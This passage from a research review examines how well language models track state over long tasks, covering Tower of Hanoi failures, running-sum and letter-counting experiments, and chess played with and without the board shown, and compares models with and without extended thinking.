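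The token limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where listing all 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one user's rerun, a model did stop "to avoid making this too long". But a list that stops early contains no illegal move. In the Apple team's data, the first error in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50, which points to real mistakes.

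A related objection is that a long list of moves is bound to contain an error even if the model understands the puzzle perfectly. The formula for horizon length implies that a model that gets 99.73% of moves right, independently of one another, would solve 92% of five-disk puzzles, 50% of eight-disk puzzles and 6% of ten-disk puzzles. Plotted against the number of disks, this decline looks like a sudden breakdown, even though the model is equally reliable at every move.

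*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea more directly. It asked for only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, so the list could grow without the puzzle changing. It also shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

However, a single error rate does not fit the Apple results. If the first error usually came around move 45 regardless of the number of disks, only about 62% of five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, would be free of errors, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The chance of an error on each move therefore seems to rise with the size of the puzzle. Both findings can be true if the error rate is roughly steady within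 a puzzle but higher in larger puzzles.

Random sampling is not the main source of these errors either. Language models normally pick each token partly at random. When the Apple team turned off this randomness for DeepSeek-R1, the model scored zero at eight disks. With sampling, it had scored 18.2% at eight disks and first scored zero at nine.

**Unsolvable puzzles.** Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three. The original experiment wrongly counted these cases as failures by the models, and the later version of the paper leaves them out. But most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves, and Claude's first error there came as early as move 4. With only six people and a boat to follow, an error that early is unlikely to come from losing track of a long history. The models may have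 had trouble applying the rule about who can be together, or may have seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

Lawsen found a smaller problem in Blocks World, where the prompt called for the shortest solution but the checker accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder in general, so a model that followed the instruction could have done unnecessary work. The prompt printed in the later version omits this instruction.

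Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the method, which is a good argument against taking the collapse as proof that they did not understand the puzzle.

Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi has little bearing on state tracking. The program is the same few lines for 3 disks or 15, and a model can write it without working out a single position. When the program runs, the computer keeps track of the disks. The Apple team made a similar argument against letting models use tools, adding that solutions to such well-known puzzles are probably in the training data. A program is the better answer for someone who only needs the puzzle solved, but failures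 to carry out the steps still count in a test of whether a model can follow a game without help, because that is the ability being tested.

### Reruns with newer models

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, along with thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. They gave each model the best strategy in advance and asked it to write the move and the resulting state at every step. In one condition, the model produced the whole solution in a single response. In another, it wrote as many steps as it could, then started a new response from the state it had reached. In the third, each step used a new call to the model, which received the current state, made one move and wrote the next state with no memory of earlier steps.

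The one-step method was generally the most reliable, even though all the models could reason at length in a single response. The main exception was GPT-5.2, which did better on larger puzzles when it could continue for several steps before restarting. So for most of these models, the length of the history was part of the problem, and a clean copy of the state helped more than continuing from their own trace.

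The one-step method also let Pushkin and Abbé measure the error rate of each move separately. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. That is too high for a 12-disk solution, since even an error rate of 0.1% would leave only about a 2% chance of making all 4,095 moves correctly. But a tester can ask for each move several times and take the most common answer, which removes most errors if the model doesn't keep giving the same wrong answer.

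This repair failed in Checker Jumping. Most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few steps when there were 12 or more checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble at 15. On such steps the majority answer is wrong, however many times the tester asks. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so they seem to depend more on the model than on the puzzle. The horizon formula uses a single error rate for every step, so it doesn't capture this pattern.

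Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by having the model look ahead when its one-step answers disagreed. The model predicted eight moves from the current state and from the one before, and the method took a vote on the resulting predictions. A move that leads to a dead end is easier to recognise once the next few states are written down. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of Checker Jumping puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17, which take 323. The extra text helped because it covered a short run of moves and started from a state that was already written out.

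*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) applied the Apple design to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and tested newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer traces did not reliably help, and the models failed in several ways, including losing track of the state.

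They treat an abrupt collapse as a sign that a model is matching patterns, because a model with a real procedure would get worse gradually. For the Tower of Hanoi, their own formula suggests otherwise, since it is the same as the one for accumulated slips. Under that formula, even a model that follows the right procedure collapses within a few disks if it has a small, constant error rate. The sharp drop shows that the newer models are not perfectly reliable over long lists, but it doesn't show why.

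Both 2026 studies show that limits on long solutions persisted in models newer than those in the Apple experiment. They tested these models only in thinking mode, so they don't show whether the three regimes also persisted.

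## Tests that build the state over many turns

Over many turns, a model has to work with its own earlier answers, including the wrong ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects accuracy on a task that needs only look-up and addition.

### A running total

The first prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model receives one or more of these words and has to reply with the total of all the values so far. In the sample conversation, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first reply should be 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39. The state is this one number. If a turn contains K words with values v₁ to v_K, the update is

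Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + v₁ + … + v_K

The tester chooses the words and supplies their values, so the model has nothing to plan and needs no outside knowledge.

The experiment uses two scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given point. Turn accuracy measures only whether the latest update was right, given what the model said before. If the model first replies 47 instead of 57, then correctly subtracts 96 to get −49, the second turn counts as right, although the run has already failed on task accuracy.

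In the main experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes received one word per turn and had to answer directly. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, however, fewer than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same result under the compounding formula. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, even though most of the smaller ones also started out almost perfect.

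Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. The models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long conversations. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, their accuracy declined slowly but stayed much higher than on the full task. The researchers attribute the difficulty to managing the state. Since removing the look-up helped so much, the difficulty seems to lie in looking up numbers and keeping the total at the same time.

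With two words per turn, every model failed without written reasoning and succeeded with it. Part of that gap comes from the ban on written work, because some Qwen3 models put the calculation inside the answer field, as in "39 + 51 = 90", and the scoring counted this as an error. With ten words per turn, models that could reason in writing also made more mistakes as the conversation went on, though the larger ones went more turns before failing.

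One experiment split a fixed number of additions into different numbers of turns. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns than with fewer long ones, and wrote more tokens in total. Gemma3-12B did best with the fewest and the most turns, and badly in between. Splitting the same arithmetic into turns can therefore change a model's accuracy, but the direction of the effect depends on the model.

### Errors that lead to more errors

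Turn accuracy also fell as the conversations went on. This score doesn't count a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn as a new error, so the decline means the models were making new mistakes more often. The cause could be the longer input or the models' own earlier errors.

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the conversation. Any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises must come from the errors, because the length hasn't changed.

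Both effects appeared. Small models did worse at turn 100 even with a perfect history. Much larger non-thinking models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect in that condition, but their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of wrong replies in the history increased. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely text, since another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a conversation full of wrong answers. The same tendency helps when the earlier text contains good examples.

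*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a related effect in seven open models answering multiple-choice science questions. When the conversation already contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the models' errors repeated one of them. Each question has only four options, so the share expected by chance depends on how many wrong options the model had already seen. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, whether or not it was correct. But copying cannot explain much of the decline in the running-sum task, because the correct total changes almost every turn and an old answer is rarely plausible.

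Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in text), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general assistant tasks) resembled it. These are rough estimates based on reading annotations, and an agent may also repeat a bad search because it can't generate a better one.

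### What thinking mode changed

Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of earlier answers that were wrong, even when all of them were. The software removed the reasoning traces from previous turns, so the models had only the words, their earlier answers and whatever they wrote on the current turn.

The paper offers two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results, may have weakened its tendency to continue the conversation in the most likely way. Alternatively, removing old traces may have let the model consider each turn independently.

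The second explanation can't account for the whole difference between the modes, because a non-thinking model has no old traces to remove and receives the same visible history of wrong answers. Removing traces could keep errors in old reasoning out of a thinking model's context, but its advantage over non-thinking mode must come from its training, the new trace, or both.

Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still showed self-conditioning, making more errors after a faulty history. The researchers had to keep the earlier reasoning in the conversation because the models stopped reasoning without it. These models therefore differed from thinking Qwen3 both in their training and in having their earlier reasoning kept, and either difference could explain the result.

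At turn 100, the thinking model has no private record of the first 99 turns, so better memory may not explain the Qwen3 result. The model could add the new value to its last answer or add up all the values again. Sinha and colleagues read the traces and observed that they do not refer back to earlier answers, which suggests that the model adds up all the values again.

The definition of turn accuracy makes this harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a model that had replied 47 and then recounted everything would correctly answer −39. Under the definition, that turn would still count as wrong, because the reply changed by −86 instead of −96. A high score after an all-wrong history is therefore consistent with recounting only if the researchers compared the replies with the true total, and the paper does not say whether they did.

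Another experiment casts doubt on whether the models could recount reliably. The models were instructed to check their previous total on each turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and often failed at the check itself, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes. Gemma3 models that reasoned in writing did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed.

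### Removing the history

If earlier errors cause later ones, removing them from the model's input should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma3-12B in non-thinking mode by keeping only the most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. This supports self-conditioning, but a shorter history also leaves the model less text to handle, and the test does not separate the two effects.

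Deleting old turns is safe in this task because the latest answer contains the whole state. In a chess game presented only as moves, deleting them would remove information the model needs to work out the position.

Wrong answers in the running-sum task also have no effects outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested errors that do have such effects in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In one of their environments, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, using tools to find the right value for each square. The researchers paused the agent at 319 points after it had entered a wrong value, edited its history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured how many of the next few unfinished squares ended up correct.

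A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. In another condition, the history was edited to show that the agent had already entered the right value, while the grid still held the wrong one. The share fell to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history. Many continuations used all 24 permitted steps, so the limit may account for part of the difference.

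A second environment, made up of everyday apps that share a database, gave a similar result. The researchers told the model that an earlier database change had either succeeded or failed. A success message lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28% when the change had not taken place, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had.

Results from Pakhomov and colleagues, who did not compare thinking modes, limit what the running-sum experiment can show about games. Deleting a bad chess move from the conversation does not undo it on the board. Without a record of the move, a model may be less likely to repeat the mistake, but it may also be wrong about the current position.

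### How much fits into one turn

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every addition were equally reliable, Gemini's result would require about 99.8% accuracy per step and GPT-5's about 99.99%.

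These figures date from September 2025 and cover models that have since been replaced, so they are a poor guide to current limits. They also come from a static problem, since the model receives all the words at once. A model that can add 2,000 numbers given together may still lose track when it receives them over 2,000 turns.

Numbers can be added in any order, just as the flips of a light switch can be counted in any order, so a transformer could in theory learn to total a long list in one pass without writing anything. The researchers argue that this is a problem only for the single-turn test, because the multi-turn version supplies the words one at a time. But by turn 100, the input contains all 100 words, and a model could in principle add them all at once instead of updating its last total.

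They therefore ran a single-turn version in which each word stands for a 2 × 2 matrix, a table of four numbers, and the model has to multiply the matrices in order. Changing the order usually changes the result. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply considerably more with it. The failure at two matrices is weak evidence about long sequences, because a single multiplication already takes eight products and four additions. The improvement with written reasoning shows that its benefit isn't confined to adding numbers.

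The benefit also depended on working through the steps in sequence. The researchers gave a non-thinking Gemma3-12B about as many tokens as its step-by-step version, but used them to generate many separate answers and took the most common one. This helped only slightly and did not match the step-by-step version.

In real games, unlike in the running-sum task, an opponent can make unexpected moves, some moves may be illegal, and the player has to choose among many options. The running-sum task also makes the state unusually easy to track, because the model's own replies restate it in full every turn.

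### Counting letters that arrive one at a time

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, used a task in which the replies contain no such record. The model receives one letter per turn and must decide which of two target letters appeared more often. The standard version has 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The researchers fixed every reply before the last as "WAIT", so the model could not write down a running count.

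At the final letter, the study split each conversation into two branches. The model answered immediately in one branch and could first think for up to 4,096 tokens in the other. Both branches had the same history, so comparing them isolates what happened between the last letter and the answer more cleanly than comparing two complete conversations would. The study covered seven models and used 200 letter sequences for each combination of length and difficulty.

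Scores depended on the probability each model gave to the correct letter. When the models answered without thinking, their average score was close to that of an uninformed guess. In all but the two easiest conditions it was slightly worse, which can happen when a model is too confident in its wrong answers. Longer sequences were harder, even though the gap between the two letter counts grew from two in a sequence of 20 to six in a sequence of 60.

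Xue and colleagues also estimated how strongly the letter at each position influenced the final answer. Every letter should count equally, but in direct answers the most recent letters had by far the most influence, the first had a little, and those in the middle had hardly any, even though all of them were still in the input. Thinking made the influence almost equal across the sequence and improved the scores at every length and difficulty.

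The traces suggest that the model recalculated the counts from the full history, as models may also do in the running-sum task. In the examples the researchers examined, the model went through the letters again, wrote intermediate counts and sometimes checked them. The traces also became much longer as the number of letters increased.

The researchers considered a simpler explanation, that thinking lets the model look more evenly at the original letters when it answers. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a model's next step. With or without thinking, attention to the original letters at the final answer was concentrated on the beginning and end of the sequence. After thinking, some attention also went to the written counts.

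This account is still tentative. Attention weights do not prove what caused an answer, and the detailed traces were selected examples. A model that answers directly might keep a hidden count but fail to use it, and the study did not look inside the models for one. All seven models use fairly little computation per token, so the largest models may behave differently.

Because the replies were fixed as "WAIT", the models could think only at the end and had no earlier counts to build on. The experiment shows that models can reconstruct a state from a long history by thinking, but not whether they would update their own notes if they could think and keep notes on every turn.

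Direct answers did not improve with practice. In a second experiment, the models played ten 20-letter games in one conversation without extended reasoning, and were told after each game whether they had been right. Over the ten games, they became more confident, gave less probability to the correct answer and relied even more on the last letter. The conversation also grew longer with each game, so the feedback may not have caused the decline.

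### Finding a rule in the moves

Thinking can also help a model use a history that it doesn't need to add up. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models records of rock-paper-scissors games in which some players followed hidden rules. In one test, a player's move depended only on the opponent's previous move. The researchers supplied the true history at every step and asked for the next move, so earlier wrong predictions could not affect later ones.

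DeepSeek-V4-Flash predicted 52.5% of moves correctly in its chat mode and 93.3% in its reasoning mode, compared with about 33% for random guessing. In cases where the model had identified the player's rule, it scored 66.7% in chat mode and 97.2% in reasoning mode, so part of the benefit came from applying the rule correctly after finding it. The rule depends only on the previous move, so the test requires little state tracking.

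As the records grew from 100 rounds to 1,000, the models' accuracy at finding the rules generally stayed flat or fell, although a simple statistical method identified every player at every length. The seven model configurations included DeepSeek's reasoning mode, so reasoning did not remove this difficulty.

Wang and colleagues also had the models continue the games for 1,000 rounds, with each new move depending on their own earlier moves. The stronger models got slightly worse at following the rules in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the weaker ones stayed roughly constant. If self-conditioning were equally strong in every task, the models should have kept getting worse, so the effect may depend on the task or on the kind of mistake in the history.

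### Deciding when to stop

In Xue and colleagues' main experiment, the model could not answer until it had received every letter. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) allowed models to answer early in a medical diagnosis task, where evidence arrived in stages and the model could either wait for more or submit a diagnosis. It compared seven models with thinking on and off, using the same cases and evidence.

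With thinking on, the models submitted too early in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases, and accuracy fell for six of the seven. When they submitted, all seven also gave the correct diagnosis a lower probability than they did without thinking. These results show that a model can lose accuracy overall if thinking leads it to commit too soon. They don't show that thinking made the models worse at combining the evidence they had, because the models often stopped before receiving the rest.

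*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* used a task in which participants first choose what evidence to collect and then draw a conclusion from it, and measured the two abilities separately. Extended reasoning improved the conclusions greatly but the choice of evidence only modestly. In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, models repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs, and thinking shifted them towards a more human-like mix of random choices and deliberate attempts to learn about uncertain options. In a game where the player has to look around or ask questions to learn the state, better use of past evidence may therefore bring only a small gain if the model still looks in the wrong places or stops looking too soon.

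## Chess with the board shown and with the board hidden

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same chess positions both with the board shown and with only the moves given. It comes closest to the two-way comparison needed to isolate state tracking.

The 1,000 positions come from games that language models played against each other. When the board is shown, the model receives the position as one line of Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the pieces row by row, then whose turn it is, the castling rights and two move counters. When the board is hidden, the model receives the game as a conversation, with one side's moves as its own earlier replies and the opponent's as the user's messages. These conversations averaged 47 turns. The earlier replies contain moves but no reasoning, so the model must work out the position from the first move.

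The table gives results for the version without a list of legal moves. A "top-three" move is one of the three best according to Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A player choosing legal moves at random picks a top-three move 14.8% of the time.

| Model | Thinking | Legal, board shown | Legal, board hidden | Top-three, board shown | Top-three, board hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 98.0% | 86.9% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
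| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 85.5% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 82.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 90.7% | 43.6% | 36.0% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 71.6% | 72.7% | 29.3% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 68.4% | 77.3% | 18.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 64.2% | 75.3% | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 63.7% | 66.0% | 16.9% | 13.7% |

With the board shown, every thinking model made legal moves more often than every non-thinking one. Hiding the board lowered the thinking models' rate of legal moves by 11 to 47 percentage points. The non-thinking models did no worse, and two of them, Claude and Qwen3, improved by 9 and 11 points, which is too much to be chance with 1,000 positions. On legality alone, thinking looks like a handicap when the model has to track the game itself.

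The models rank differently on move quality than on legality. With the board hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth of the eight for legal moves but second for top-three moves. Hiding the board barely changed GPT-4.1's legal-move rate but cut its top-three rate from 29% to 20%. The share of legal moves that were top-three moves fell for all eight models without the board, including Claude (from 27% to 24%) and Qwen3 (from 26% to 23%). The non-thinking models kept producing legal moves, but those moves suited the position less well.

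### How a model can move legally without knowing the board

Liu and colleagues read the models' responses and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to reconstruct the board but struggled, especially in long games. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, which the researchers call laziness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to track the position without writing much.

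In one game of more than 80 turns, the model's side had just moved a bishop to h3. GPT-4.1 moved the piece on h3 again, to e6. Claude partly reconstructed the board, working out that it had a bishop on h3 and "a rook/queen" on e7. Doubao began to retrace the path of a knight that had gone back and forth between f7 and h8, and got stuck repeating those two squares.

GPT-4.1's shortcut requires tracking very little state. A piece that has just moved is still on its new square unless the opponent has captured it, and late in a game few other pieces remain to block its path. The study has no "stateless" baseline like the one Rezaee and colleagues used. A baseline player that always moved the same piece again would show how much of a 70% legal-move rate requires knowledge of the board.

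The lengths of the games support this reading, because rebuilding the board gets riskier as a game goes on, while continuing from the last move does not. The average conversation has about 94 messages, apparently counting each side's separately. For the non-thinking models, games with legal and illegal moves were about equally long. For DeepSeek-R1, the averages were 72 messages for legal moves and 112 for illegal ones. Doubao's averages were close to DeepSeek-R1's, and o3's were 88 and 129.

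The non-thinking models' scores with the board shown are also a poor upper limit for their scores with it hidden. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave each model a FEN line and a square, and asked which piece stood there and what its legal moves were. DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao named the piece correctly every time, and more than 99% of the moves they listed were legal. Qwen3-235B named the piece correctly 80.5% of the time, and only about half of its listed moves were legal. A model that misreads the board that often loses little when the board is hidden. A history of moves may even be a more familiar input than the board. GPT-4.1's legal rate rose from 68.4% to 75.4% when it received the game's past moves in standard notation along with the board.

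This test also rules out the possibility that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao failed with the board hidden because they hadn't learned the rules. They had learned how the pieces move but often had the position wrong.

### What a list of legal moves restores

The study also ran every condition with a list of the legal moves in the prompt. The list reveals much of the position, because each entry names a square that holds one of the player's pieces and a square that piece can move to. With the list, every model moved legally at least 94% of the time, even when the board was hidden.

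The list also restored much of the move quality for some thinking models. Hiding the board lowered Doubao's share of top-three moves by 23 points without the list (from 36.0% to 12.9%), but by only 7 points with it (from 39.1% to 32.1%). Gemini's loss shrank from 19 points to 7. Since the conversation was just as long with the list as without it, most of the damage to these two models seems to come from not knowing the position rather than from the long input. The list helped DeepSeek-R1 less, reducing its loss from 13 points to 10.

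### Few matched pairs

The table contains no closely matched pair. Qwen3-235B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with thinking on or off, but Liu and colleagues tested both only with it off.

DeepSeek-R1, which thinks before answering, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, are the closest to a matched pair because they share a base model. With the board shown and no reasoning allowed in the response, V3 made legal moves 66.2% of the time, 16 points behind R1. With the board hidden and visible reasoning allowed, V3 reached 78.5%, 34 points ahead of R1. The study used a January 2025 version of R1 and a March 2025 version of V3, so V3's later training may explain part of the difference. V3 was also one of the models that tended to continue from the last move, so its high rate of legal moves doesn't show that it tracked the game better.

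With the board shown, Liu and colleagues compared the same non-thinking models with and without permission to reason in the visible answer. Reasoning did not make their moves legal more often. GPT-4.1, Claude and Qwen3 were 2 to 7 points more accurate when they had to answer with the move alone, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 was less accurate. Reasoning raised the models' top-three rates by 0.3 to 4 points. The study did not ban reasoning with the board hidden, so it can't show how written reasoning affects a given model's ability to track the board.

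### Did the thinking models run out of room?

Thinking models could write up to 16,384 tokens and non-thinking ones up to 4,096. Even the larger budget may have been too small for a long game. When Liu and colleagues collected good answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao to train another model, the answers averaged about 5,000 tokens, even though the prompt showed the board. With the board hidden, a model also has to rebuild the position. If writing out a board takes 100 tokens, doing so after each of 94 half-moves (moves by one player) would take 9,400 tokens, so the model could do this once but not go back and check.

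The study's league games suggest that cut-off answers are not the whole explanation. A trace that reaches its limit normally leaves no move to read, and the researchers counted unreadable answers separately from illegal moves. In Doubao's games without a list of legal moves, hiding the board raised the share of illegal moves from 8.7% to 39.2%, while the share of unreadable answers fell from 16.9% to 2.8%. However, the 23 games that Doubao lost with the board hidden were short, averaging 15 moves, so the limit could still have mattered in the longer games of the 1,000-position test.

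### Whole games between models

In the league, models played complete games against each other and received ratings on the Glicko scale, which resembles the Elo ratings used in human chess but includes a margin of uncertainty. A model that gave an illegal or unreadable move could retry up to five times before losing the game.

Without a list of legal moves, Doubao's rating fell from 1743 with the board shown to 1276 with it hidden. GPT-4.1's fell from 1623 to 1237, although its rate of legal moves in the 1,000-position test did not fall. GPT-4.1 lost all eight of its blindfold games. That is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that its legal moves came from shortcuts. A player choosing at random from the legal moves had a rating of 1524.

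o3 dropped from 1948 to 1636, but this is weak evidence that it played worse. It won all 16 of its blindfold games, 15 of them because the opponent could not produce a legal move. With the board shown, it won 15 and lost 13. A lower rating after a perfect record implies that o3's blindfold opponents were weak, so the two ratings do not measure the cost of hiding the board. They do show that o3 could outlast other models in games that it won after 19 moves on average.

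When the models had the list of legal moves, hiding the board changed their ratings much less. GPT-4.1 scored 1686 with the board and 1699 without it, while Claude scored 1654 with it and 1625 without. No language model in the study won a game against Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players.

### Asking for the board itself

Liu and colleagues also asked models to write out the position for 100 of the hidden-board conversations. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 5% of cases and Doubao in 1%.

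Those scores are much lower than the models' legal-move rates of about 44%. A legal move requires knowing only a few squares, whereas a board counts as correct only if every square is right. A FEN line also ends with the number of the current move, and many answers got this number wrong. The researchers do not say how many of the failures came from this number alone. They also did not test a non-thinking model on this task, so the result shows that these two thinking models tracked long games badly, but not that thinking made them worse at it.

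Other results suggest that the difficulty starts well before turn 47. Świechowski and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from formal rules, gave the exact chess position after ten moves in only a quarter of trials. Harang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a non-thinking model, on 10,000 human games cut off after 5 to 50 moves. To score each board the model wrote, they played random sequences of four moves from it and checked whether those sequences were also legal on the true board. About 60% of the sequences passed for the shortest games and 1.5% for the longest. If all four moves are equally likely to be legal, the chance for a single move fell from about 88% to 35%.

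GPT-4o's own next move was nevertheless almost always legal, even after long games. A model can therefore continue a game plausibly even when it cannot write down the position. GPT-4o's moves were legal much more often than GPT-4.1's were in ChessArena, perhaps because the two studies used different games and notation. Harang and colleagues used human games in standard notation, which names the piece that moves. Liu and colleagues used games between language models, in notation that gives the move's source and target squares. In their example, a knight shuttles between two squares, which human players rarely do.

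A network can track the position in ordinary chess games in a single pass, without writing any reasoning, if it has been trained to do so. *Chess-World-Model* trained small networks this way, with between 3 million and about 43 million parameters, to give the complete position after every move. An answer counted only if all 75 parts of it were right, including the castling rights and move counters. On human games, performance had largely stopped improving by 18 million parameters. On games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths, designs still differed in performance at the largest size, so success on human games may rest partly on familiar patterns.

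### When the model can look at the board

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, December 2025) is a benchmark that did not require models to track the board. It started a new conversation for every move and left out the game's history, but gave the model three tools to fetch the current board, list the legal moves and make a move.

Reasoning models still won far more often. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the 29 other models won 0.7%.

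Much of this gap comes from trouble using the game's tools rather than from weak chess. A model lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action, or if it used ten conversation turns without moving. These errors ended 71.9% of the non-reasoning models' games and 24.4% of the reasoning models'. The random opponent almost never won by checkmate. Non-reasoning models that could use the tools usually drew because they could not checkmate their opponent. GPT-4o, one of the best of them, drew 90% of its games and won 3.3%.

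Comparing one model at different effort levels isolates the effect of reasoning better than these averages do. o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves with low effort and 4.2% with medium effort, where a blunder is a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. Among models tested at several effort levels, higher effort also improved results against the random player by up to 20 points. Longer reasoning therefore helps a model play chess even when the board is available.

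Kolasani and colleagues then varied the setup for o4-mini at low reasoning effort and scored each version from 0 to 100, where 50 means as many wins as losses.

| What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Board and legal moves through tools | 73.3 |
| The same, plus all previous moves | 76.7 |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt | 96.7 |
| The same, plus all previous moves | 95.0 |

Putting the information in the prompt helped far more than adding the move history. Each score comes from only 30 games, so the small effects of the history may be noise. Grok 3 Mini showed a different pattern, with the history raising its score from 61.7 to 75.0 when it used the tools but lowering it from 71.7 to 66.7 when everything was in the prompt. A chess position contains almost everything a player needs, so it makes sense that past moves add little once the board is visible.

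Even with the board and the legal moves available, the models of 2025 were weak players. The researchers estimated a rating of 758 for o3 at low effort, against an average of 611 for players on chess.com. Newer models are better. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) quotes a public rating list from 27 October 2026 that puts GPT-6 Astra at 1531 with high effort and 1745 with extra-high effort. These ratings may not be on the same scale as o3's, but they can be compared with each other. On the Elo scale, a lead of 214 points means an expected score of about 77% in games between the two effort levels. The ratings do not show whether the extra effort improved tracking or planning.

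### Blindfold games in 2026

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (June 2026) includes four complete blindfold games by newer systems. Fugu is a language model that passes each request to one of several models from other companies, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the chess games, it received a list of five to nine opening moves, then only the opponent's latest move, written as its starting and ending squares, with no board or list of legal moves.

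Fugu won all four games by checkmate, in 25 to 33 moves. Three of the opponents were unnamed leading models that played under the same conditions, and the fourth was Stockfish, limited to a rating of about 2100, the strength of a human expert. According to Stockfish's analysis, Fugu made no blunders or mistakes in any game.

The full records show that Fugu played 82 moves from memory and its three language-model opponents played another 60 between them. All of these moves fit into complete games that ended in checkmate, whereas many of the 2025 league games ended because a player could not find a legal move. The games also contain errors that a legality check would miss. On move 19 of one game, the model playing White put its queen on a3, where a bishop took it for nothing. The model may have lost track of the bishop or overlooked the capture.

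Sakana AI was testing its own product and describes the games as selected examples, not as an estimate of how often Fugu wins. Such a selection would leave out any games that ended early with an illegal move. The games are also shorter than the ChessArena average of 47 turns. They show that mid-2026 systems can sometimes follow a whole game from the moves alone, but not how reliably they do so.

They also can't show what thinking contributed, because Sakana AI did not repeat them with thinking turned off. Each game ran in one continuous session, but it is unclear from the description whether the reasoning from earlier moves stayed in the input, so the models may have carried the position forward or rebuilt it for each move. Fugu may also have sent successive moves to different models, which may not have seen the reasoning behind each other's moves.

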